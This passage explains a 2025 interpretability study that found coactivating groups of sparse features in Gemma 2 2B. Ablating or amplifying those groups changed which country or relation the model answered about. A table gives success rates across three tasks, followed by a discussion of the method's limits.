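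Intervening on a group of features is a stronger test than describing its shape. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, took the most active dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as one asking for the capital of China. They connected features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, the rest formed separate groups. Two or three of these groups usually affected the output much more than the others.

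Ablating the group for China made the model name the capitals of other countries. Ablating it while amplifying the group for Nigeria usually made the model answer as if the question were about Nigeria. Deng and colleagues could also change the relation, for example from a country's capital to its language, or change both at once. The table gives the proportion of attempts that produced the intended answer.

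| What they changed | Facts about countries | Translating words | Transforming verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as the country | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital or language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

This is good evidence that, for facts about countries, the model represents the country and the relation separately enough for an experimenter to replace either one. The evidence is weaker for the other tasks, where single groups did not have clear effects, so the researchers merged several that seemed relevant. The verb tasks worked best with groups chosen for each prompt. The method also discards features that are active in many contexts, including any general-purpose ones that the groups might share.
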